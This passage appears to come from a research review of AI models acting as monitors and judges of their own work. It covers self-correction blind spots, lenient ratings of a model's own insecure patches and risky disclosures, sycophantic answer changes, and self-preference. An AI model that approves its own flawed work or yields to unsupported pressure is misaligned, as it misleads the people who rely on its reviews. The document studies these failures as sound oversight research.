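In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. In every condition, they told the model to check its reasoning and name anything that looked wrong, which removed one difference between Tsui's two versions. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool output, or a block of the system message labeled as memory. They counted how often the model explicitly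 rejected the claim.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items in each. In 10 of them, at least one outside role significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, and the best role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. On one set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never named the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 93% of the time when the same claim reappeared as a user's message.

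Drawing attention to the claim by repeating it inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. Setting the claim apart with brackets or other neutral markup raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. Separating the claim from the surrounding text therefore explains part of the effect, and the role adds a further 30 points. A general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not substitute for either, and the model named the wrong result only 3.3% of the time.

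Chen and colleagues conclude that models lack "addressability", a practiced way to single out a claim in their own reasoning and reject it. Tsui instead emphasizes missing correction sequences, but both attribute the problem to post-training, and both could be right. The evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation is that models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Final answers improved little when the claim appeared in an outside role, so the main change was in what the model reported.

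A model that silently works around an error may still give its user a good answer, but it fails as a monitor because it does not report the error. The model may also fail to work around the error. In a separate test on problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B used the wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. A single instruction to treat the memory block as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%, so labeling a claim as external does not guarantee that the model will check it.

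These effect sizes apply only to problems where the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, because Chen and colleagues excluded the rest. Models that already identified most errors in their own reasoning had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified every error in every condition of a small additional test.

### Rating code in three settings

Developers often want a monitor to give a score or a decision instead of a correction. Khullar and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate work in three conditions:

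- **Same turn:** the model writes a piece of code and rates it in the same reply.
- **Previous turn:** the code is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the code is in a user turn, with no indication that the model wrote it.

They use the term "self-attribution bias" for the tendency to give more favorable ratings in the first two conditions. In their main coding tests, the model had written the code in all three conditions, so authorship can't explain a difference between the ratings.

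One experiment used patches for real software problems, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. GPT-5's ratings of its patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same turn. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

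Another test used patches with planted security weaknesses, so any increase in approval made the results worse. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as its own action. Reversals toward a stricter rating were five to ten times less common.

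Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but that study measured whether a model recovers from an error in the middle of a reply, while Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates a finished piece of work. Learning to backtrack does not necessarily make a model a stricter judge of what it has already submitted.

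Stating who wrote the code also had little effect. In a fresh context, the researchers told the model that it had written a patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across these conditions, on a 10-point scale. The researchers tested ratings of a single patch, not choices between labeled answers from different models. The result suggests that deleting the words "your code" from a prompt will not remove the bias if the code stays in an assistant turn.

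### Why the bias is strongest on a model's own text

Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches in the same formats to test whether a follow-up question elicits higher ratings than a question in a fresh context, whoever wrote the code. Ratings rose mainly when the rater had also written the patch. If the format alone were responsible, ratings of other models' patches should have risen just as much.

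Some models were exceptions to this pattern and also became more lenient about risky computer actions they hadn't generated. When the researchers presented essays from other sources as the model's own, the average change ranged from 0.74 points more lenient, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, to 2.42 points harsher, for Gemma 3 27B. Seven of the ten models became harsher on average. Placing someone else's text in the assistant turn doesn't reliably make models harsher or more lenient.

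For the bias to depend on who really wrote the text, a model must process its own writing differently from similar writing by others. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a difference. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. Lower entropy means that the model is more certain.

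The researchers had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers, and placing the text in an assistant turn lowered entropy further. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had no lower entropy when reading Llama's answers than when reading other models' answers, and placement had only a modest effect on its entropy.

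The difference grew with model size, from close to zero at around 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 at around 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. After supervised fine-tuning on example responses, it was more certain about its own text only in assistant turns. After training on preferences between responses, it was more certain in user turns as well. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap.

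Part of the explanation is that a model's own text is mostly predictable to it. When a token is expected, the model tends to become more certain about the next one. The researchers found an internal signal that tracks how surprising each incoming token is. Entropy fell when they shifted the activations towards low surprise and rose when they shifted them towards high surprise.

These results help explain how a model could react differently to its own patch and to a similar patch from another model, even when both appear in an assistant turn and nothing says who wrote them. They don't explain the lenient ratings, because the researchers did not measure ratings. Greater certainty about the next token doesn't imply approval, since a model could become more certain that a patch is bad.

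Other evidence also suggests that greater certainty alone doesn't cause leniency. If it did, models should also be lenient about their own text in user turns, yet GPT-5 separated its good and bad patches almost perfectly in a fresh context. The trend with model size doesn't fit either. Smaller models tended to show larger shifts in the question-answering tests by Khullar and colleagues, though much of the text in those tests was not the models' own. At most, a model's recognition of its own text may combine with the assistant turn to make it more lenient.

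G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B to report whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. The model was often right, apparently because it compared the answer with the topic it had planned from the prompt. Changing the stored representation of the prompt reversed the model's report, and the internal signals for surprise and entropy were not involved. Explicit recognition thus works separately from the automatic gain in certainty. This would fit the finding that telling a model who wrote a text barely changes its rating, but nobody has tested the connection directly.

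An earlier experiment measured confidence in answers rather than in the next token. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and later to give a final answer. Before the final answer, they either left the first one visible in the assistant turn or replaced it with "xx". They also gave the model advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it or gave no useful information. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the first answer raised the model's confidence in that choice by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

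Simple copying explains only part of this. In an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real one. It was clearly rereading the question, though it still left an obvious error in place about a quarter of the time. The main comparison is between a visible and a hidden answer, so it doesn't show whether someone else's answer would have had the same effect.

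### Why tests on fixed examples overstate a self-monitor

Because of this pattern, Khullar and colleagues warn about testing a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples the model did not write. If the bias appears mainly when a model rates its own output, a test without that output will miss it. A follow-up question will then seem to work as well as a fresh context, and a developer may choose it because it is simpler to build and uses less compute, since the model can reuse computation from the conversation so far.

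The same error makes the pass mark too low. Suppose that a monitor's ratings of bad patches in the test are spread evenly between 0 and 5, so the developer approves any patch rated above 5 and expects no bad ones to get through. In use, the monitor rates its own bad patches 1.5 points higher, so their ratings are spread evenly between 1.5 and 6.5. Now 30% of them (1.5 / 5) pass, which the developer could not have seen from the original test.

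The researchers illustrate the argument by comparing an AUROC of 0.99 on another model's code, in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, with 0.89 and 0.92 on a model's own code. But Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy test, while GPT-5 rated them in the on-policy test. Some of the gap could arise because Claude Sonnet 4 is a better judge of these patches or less sensitive to the format. Two other results support the argument more firmly. GPT-5's own AUROC fell when only the format changed, and the bias was weaker when models rated each other's patches.

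Putting the fixed examples into assistant turns doesn't solve the problem, because a model can sometimes detect that it did not write them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the assistant turns of several models and later asked the models whether someone else had written any of it. When the text argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model identified it as inserted in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how it was inserted. The model never identified its own text as inserted.

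Models also reacted to inserted text without identifying it as foreign. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, often returned to its usual preference while still saying that the inserted words were its own. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual choice. When asked only to continue a conversation, models almost never mentioned that an earlier turn had been replaced. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model has accepted the text as its own just because it doesn't object.

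Superficial cues can distort such tests too. Hidden formatting tags, accidentally added by the evaluation software, changed how often models denied having written a text. Some models were also more likely to identify a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. If a model treats an inserted bad patch as someone else's and rates it strictly, the test will again overstate how strictly it rates its own bad patches. The same problem affects Tsui's experiments, where the errors came from other sources. A model that treated an inserted error as someone else's might correct it more readily than an equally fixable mistake of its own, which would make the measured blind spot too small.

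Khullar and colleagues note that developers can avoid the bias fairly easily by moving the work to be judged into a fresh context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) develops this idea into a working method but does not measure the blind spot itself. Developers who keep the follow-up format need to test the monitor on work it has just produced, which is easy for code with automatic tests but expensive when people must supply the labels. They also need to repeat the test with new examples whenever they replace the model, because the old model's examples are someone else's text to the new one.

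## Changing how the question about an answer is put

Other experiments keep the answer the same and change only the request to judge it. Researchers ask for a score or a comparison, ask whether the answer is right or whether it is wrong, or object to the answer and see if the model backs down. The baseline is how often the model contradicts itself when the request doesn't change.

### Repeating the identical question

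In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight models judge the same texts three times, with the same prompt and settings. They scored each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 as good agreement. When the models labeled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a news article, Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen 3 scored 0.79. On the MT-Bench conversations, they scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively.

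Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat this as a drawback, but the drops are no larger than the usual spread between runs. It is safer to conclude that turning off sampling makes a judge repeat its verdicts without making them more accurate.

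Some of the variation comes from close comparisons. The people who judged the MT-Bench conversations agreed with each other at an alpha of only 0.478. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons contributing most to measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on two nearly equal responses can still rank a set of models correctly, though this doesn't help a developer who needs a verdict on one patch.

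Random variation can also look like yielding, because a model that changes its answer after an objection might have changed it anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, correct for this with a matched control. They replay conversations in which a model answers, a user objects and the model answers again, then replay them with only the objection deleted. They subtract the rate of changed answers without the objection from the rate with it. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On the longer problems in an arithmetic task, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

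### Scores, comparisons and yes-or-no questions

A judge can score two responses separately or choose between them directly, and the results may conflict. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines this conflict, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found it widespread, even when each response's score was the average of two. Leading models such as GPT-5-Chat were more consistent.

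A judge that gives two responses the same score and then prefers one of them is not necessarily contradicting itself. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings cluster near the top of the scale. If both responses get 5 out of 5, the scale may have had no room to show the difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where the choices look decisive but the average scores are almost equal. The contradiction is clear only if the judge reliably scores one response higher and then chooses the other. The choice of scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), scores from 0 to 5 matched human ratings best.

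A yes-or-no question is the coarsest scale of all, and it adds a possible preference for one of the two words. Huang and Zhang tested for this with 240 short moral stories. They asked "was the action wrong?" in some replays and "was the action acceptable?" in others. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of these, so they define the bias as

β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1.

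If a model says "yes" to the first question 50% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, β is −0.2, a lean towards "no". Without an objection, β stayed within 6.6 percentage points of zero. Objections clearly shifted β towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and objection, and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A lean towards "no" can bias the result when a developer uses only one of the two questions. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable and a user objects. If the developer then asks "was it acceptable?", backing down means saying "no", so the lean makes the model look more compliant. If the developer asks "was it wrong?", backing down means saying "yes", so the same lean makes the model look firmer. Averaging the results of the two questions removes the bias only if the lean can shift the replies to both.

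The wording of a question also affects factual answers. *FramingQA* (2026) holds the evidence fixed and varies whether the question names the right answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact.

### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

Researchers can read the probabilities a model assigns to different texts instead of asking it for a verdict. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model matches plural verbs to plural subjects, they could give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Or they could quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model's answers reflected its predictions perfectly, the probabilities would be the same both times.

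They tested six models, from a small Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words;
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences.

Reading a model's probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording became less like predicting the next word. Models that did better than guessing were more accurate when they saw both sentences than when they judged each one alone.

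Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. The models they tested are old, but Kumaran (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The probabilities a model gives its answers track whether those answers are right, while the confidence it states in words mostly tracks how ready it is to commit to an answer.

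But probabilities can't replace a validator in general. They work for judging grammar because grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, but a popular misconception can be more probable than the truth. Many companies also don't reveal their models' probabilities. OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

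### When a user objects

Models often give in when a user disagrees with them, yet developers rely on them to judge between conflicting answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) investigated why models behave so differently by giving eight of them the same disagreements, both as objections from a user and as conflicting answers to judge. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and the 1,500 multiple-choice questions covered common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects.

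Kim and Khashabi looked for questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer as an objection to the other's. About half of the tested model's first answers were right. When the first answer was wrong, they chose an objection that was right. In one condition, the objection arrived as a user's follow-up message. In another, the model saw its own answer and the other model's answer in a single message and had to choose the more accurate one.

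The table shows how often the eight models adopted the rival answer, on average. The last column divides the second figure by the first, which gives the factor by which a change of answer raises the odds that the first answer was wrong.

| How the rival answer appeared | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |
| Formal follow-up, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
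| Formal follow-up, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 1.5 |
| Formal follow-up, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 1.9 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 1.5 |
| Casual remark on where the arguments part | 38.1% | 58.8% | 1.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 |

Of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini adopted the rival answer more often when it came in a follow-up with full reasoning than when the two answers were shown side by side, though the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80.3% of its right answers in the follow-up and 43.4% in the side-by-side comparison.

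Besides changing who seems to be speaking, the side-by-side format moves the model's first answer out of the assistant turn, which should make the model more likely to choose the rival answer. Most models instead chose the rival answer more often in the follow-up format, so the follow-up must have had an effect strong enough to outweigh that of moving the answer. But the instructions differ too, so the experiment doesn't show that the user's disagreement caused the whole gap.

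Adding reasoning made even wrong objections more persuasive. Models gave up 16.4% of their right answers when the formal objection contained only an answer letter and 45.2% when it contained a full argument. Argument quality also mattered somewhat. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. When a model kept its answer, its own argument scored 2.58 points higher than the objection on average, and when it changed its answer, the objection scored 0.89 points higher.

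The remark "The answer should be C" was the most persuasive, although it gives no reason. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual, assertive feedback can sway models more than a detailed critique. However, only their formal messages included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account. A model might also treat "should be" as a correction from someone who has the answer key. Informality can't be the whole explanation, because "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is just as casual and had much less effect.

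Huang and Zhang also found that the kind of objection matters. On the moral stories, a user's fairly confident statement of the opposite view raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the challenge (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1). The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single score for how easily a model gives way therefore depends heavily on which objection the researchers chose.

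### Why a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

The tendency to give way seems to conflict with the evidence that models stick to answers that appear in their own turn. Kumaran and colleagues could measure both tendencies in their experiment on city latitudes because they read Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities of the two options. This added nothing to the conversation, so they knew how confident the model had been even when they later hid that answer from it.

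The prompt also stated the imaginary adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations of stated accuracy, type of advice (supporting, opposing or blank) and visible or hidden answer.

When the advice was blank and the model could see its first answer, it never changed that answer. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed 39.2% of the answers it could see and 85.0% of those hidden from it. Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to change it, but disagreement still had a large effect.

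Because the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, the researchers could calculate how much the advice should matter. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, an ideal Bayesian reasoner who hears the opposite answer should end up with a confidence of

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the reasoner becomes less sure but keeps its answer. It should switch only when p is lower than a. Gemma switched far more readily. When its answer was hidden and the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma usually changed its mind unless its confidence was above 0.96. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip, Gemma usually changed its mind if its confidence was below 0.77.

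On average, the model's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but rose only 1.1 times as far as it should have after supporting advice. Sycophancy would not produce this pattern, because a model that simply deferred to others should overreact to both kinds of advice.

Kumaran and colleagues explain the behavior with two opposing biases. Seeing its first answer makes the model more confident without new evidence, and opposing advice lowers its confidence too much. Confidence was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible and there was no advice, and 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the biases partly canceled, leaving confidence 0.09 too high. A statistical model with these two biases and the initial confidence, fitted to general-knowledge questions, also predicted Gemma's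 behavior on school mathematics.

The extra confidence depends on whether the visible answer is presented as the model's own. When the researchers said that it came from another model, the bias disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming the author of a patch in a fresh context hardly affected its rating. The two results are compatible if attributing a model's answer to another model weakens an existing commitment to it, but labelling pasted text as the model's own doesn't create that commitment.

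Most of the detailed evidence comes from one fairly small model, though GPT-4o showed both biases. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports biases toward initial choices in experiments with 19 models. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may explain the overreaction to disagreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give reason to doubt this. They challenged three small open models after each stage of training and counted how often the models abandoned right answers. All three abandoned them most often before any assistant training, at rates of 59% to 78%, and preference training raised the rate in only one.

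### Arguments from the model itself and from other models

An objection usually combines an argument with a sign that someone disagrees. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to isolate the argument. They told a model to argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, the same model or another one answered the question. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument with the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct."

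One study tested seven models on 2,052 questions from 57 subjects. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, where it is easier to make a plausible case for another answer.

Every model gave up its answer more often when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. This fits the finding from Kumaran and colleagues. A model seems to give extra weight to text presented as its own, whether the text supports or opposes its current answer.

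Without that label, a model's own arguments were about as persuasive as those of other models. On average, other models' arguments changed answers 1.6 points less often, although some models were persuaded more by their own arguments and others less. The model receiving the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in the results, and the model writing it accounted for 12.0%. The models that were hardest to persuade also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments.

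For each question, the researchers then selected the argument that had changed the answers of the most models. These arguments raised the average rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. The gain may be smaller for a new model, since the researchers chose the arguments for their success against the same seven models.

On average, ten-sentence arguments changed hardly more answers than one-sentence arguments. Nikeghbal and colleagues contrast this with Kim and Khashabi's finding that objections with more reasoning are more persuasive. But Kim and Khashabi's shortest objection contained no reasoning, whereas even a one-sentence argument contains some. Both results would follow if including a reason matters more than how long it is.

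### When changing an answer is reasonable

A model can have good reason to change its answer after an objection. If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection multiplies the odds of an error by six, so an answer that had an 80% chance of being right now has a 40% chance. A model that had learned this from experience would be right to reconsider, even if the user gave no reason.

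How often a model changes its answers can't show on its own whether it yields too easily. *Who Flips?* tests only wrong arguments against right answers, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user adds no new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Training that reduces the first can also reduce the second.

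Kim and Khashabi tested both right and wrong first answers. In every format, the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were not simply giving in. But the remark "The answer should be C" led to more changes without making them more selective. If half of the first answers are right, the side-by-side format improves accuracy by about 12 points and the blunt remark by about 9.

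Without an answer key, researchers can compare how much a model's confidence changes with how much the evidence justifies. Kumaran and colleagues do this by telling the model how accurate the adviser is. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar Bayesian standard to separate sycophancy from rational updating. Gemma's tendency to follow an adviser described as no more accurate than a coin flip is strong evidence of an error, because it can't be justified by assuming that the adviser knows more than the model.

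In an arithmetic task, Huang and Zhang challenged both right and wrong answers and recorded whether each reply contained a written calculation. This distinguished two models that a count of changed answers alone would have treated alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after a fairly confident opinion and 65 after a mild challenge. Most kinds of polite objection raised the share of its replies that showed a calculation from 15% to at least 70%, and roughly nine in ten of these replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without a written calculation, and after the fairly confident opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

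The check is imperfect, since a model may calculate without showing it. Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to give up a mistake. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer with a flawed derivation, the model abandoned it under challenge much less often than it abandoned a wrong answer with no derivation.

A developer who asks a model to check its work should avoid implying a verdict in the request. In a small test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned right answers when a critique included the words "you previously evaluated incorrectly". When the researchers removed those words but kept a critique of the reasoning, neither model abandoned any right answers.

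## Letting models score their own work against the work of others

A model that picks its own answer over another model's may be right. It shows self-preference only if it favors its own answers by more than their quality justifies. To measure this, researchers need an independent standard of quality, which the earliest studies lacked. Most studies of this kind hide who wrote each answer, so any favoritism has to come from the text.

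### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, choose the better of two summaries, and say which of two summaries was their own. GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of people and the other models with 73.5% accuracy.

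All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers had no quality ratings, but they found that the rates at which two competing models preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards should prefer its own 30% of the time. If GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time, each model is choosing its own summary in at least some of the same comparisons.

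The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model was at recognizing its summaries, the more it favored them. However, models trained to compare summaries by length or number of vowels followed the same trend, so training unrelated to authorship can also make recognition and favoritism change together. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were also poor judges. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 58% of GPT-3.5's choices and 89% of Llama 2's, compared with 25% of GPT-4's. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as preliminary.

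Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes as the standard of quality. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. They defined bias as

P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other).

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates, 0.520, was its bias, the highest of eight models. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a small number of careless votes could account for many of its losses. A good judge would disagree with those votes whoever had written the responses. The researchers didn't compare GPT-4 with another judge on the same pairs, so they can't say how much of the gap is specific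 to GPT-4.

They suggest that judges favor familiar text, whether or not they wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p),

where p is the probability the model gives to each of the text's n tokens. Perplexity is low when the text is predictable to the model, as its own text usually is. Most of the open models in the study chose low-perplexity responses more often than people did, and the tendency was about as strong for other models' responses as for their own. This would make self-preference a side effect of a taste for predictable text, with no need for recognition. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

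### When a model's own answer deserves to win

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can test whether a model's preference for its own answers is deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. To see whether a preference was deserved, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

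Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, preferred its own answer in these mathematics pairs, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. In such cases, stronger models generally chose their own answers more often than weaker ones did.

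The two mathematics figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one in a pair. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then 97% of its votes for itself are correct (96 of 99), even though it picks its own answer in 75% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as "gold judges" to decide which response is better. An answer key or a gold judge can show that a model was wrong to vote for its own answer, but not that it did so because the answer was its own. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, and might have voted for any plausible wrong answer.

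### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They start from the judge's average probability of voting for itself and subtract its accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which its answer really is better. They then split this difference into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

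Acc is the accuracy. ILSP ("illegitimate self-preference") is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and LSP ("legitimate self-preference") is the same probability when its answer is better. The first product is "unearned credit" and the second is "unrecognized merit". Subtracting Acc from the judge's average vote for itself, Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP, gives the formula.

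Suppose a judge's answer is better in 70% of pairs, and it votes for itself in 90% of those pairs and 50% of the rest. Its unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, its unrecognized merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and its bias is the difference, 0.08. If it recognized its better answers only 79% of the time, the two errors would almost cancel. A judge can therefore have a bias near zero and still often vote for its own worse answers, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP.

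For each question the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong. They ask the judge to compare its own wrong answer with a right one, then repeat the comparison with only the judge's answer replaced by the other model's wrong answer. If the judge is simply bad at the question, it should vote for each wrong answer about equally often, so only the extra votes for its own answer count as self-preference.

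In this invented example with four questions, each figure is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer:

| Question | Judge's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Without the control, the judge appears to have a self-preference of 0.60. But it votes for the other model's mistakes with probability 0.55, so the control accounts for about 92% of the apparent effect. The researchers then use a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. The result here is 1.1, which is too small to rule out chance with four questions.

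Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute that 89.6% to evaluator uncertainty, meaning that the judge can't tell which answer is better. But the control shows only that the judge treats other models' mistakes much as it treats its own, so the judge could instead be confidently wrong about both.

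The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge voted for the other model's mistakes more often than for its own. The average therefore understates the bias that remains in the most biased judges. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own mistakes 54.1% of the time and for the other model's about 34%, so more than a third of the effect remained. A similar share remained for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions, at 23.3 of 65.4 points. Some of these estimates are based on very few mistakes, such as 20 for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics.

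The control also changes which models look biased. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgment.

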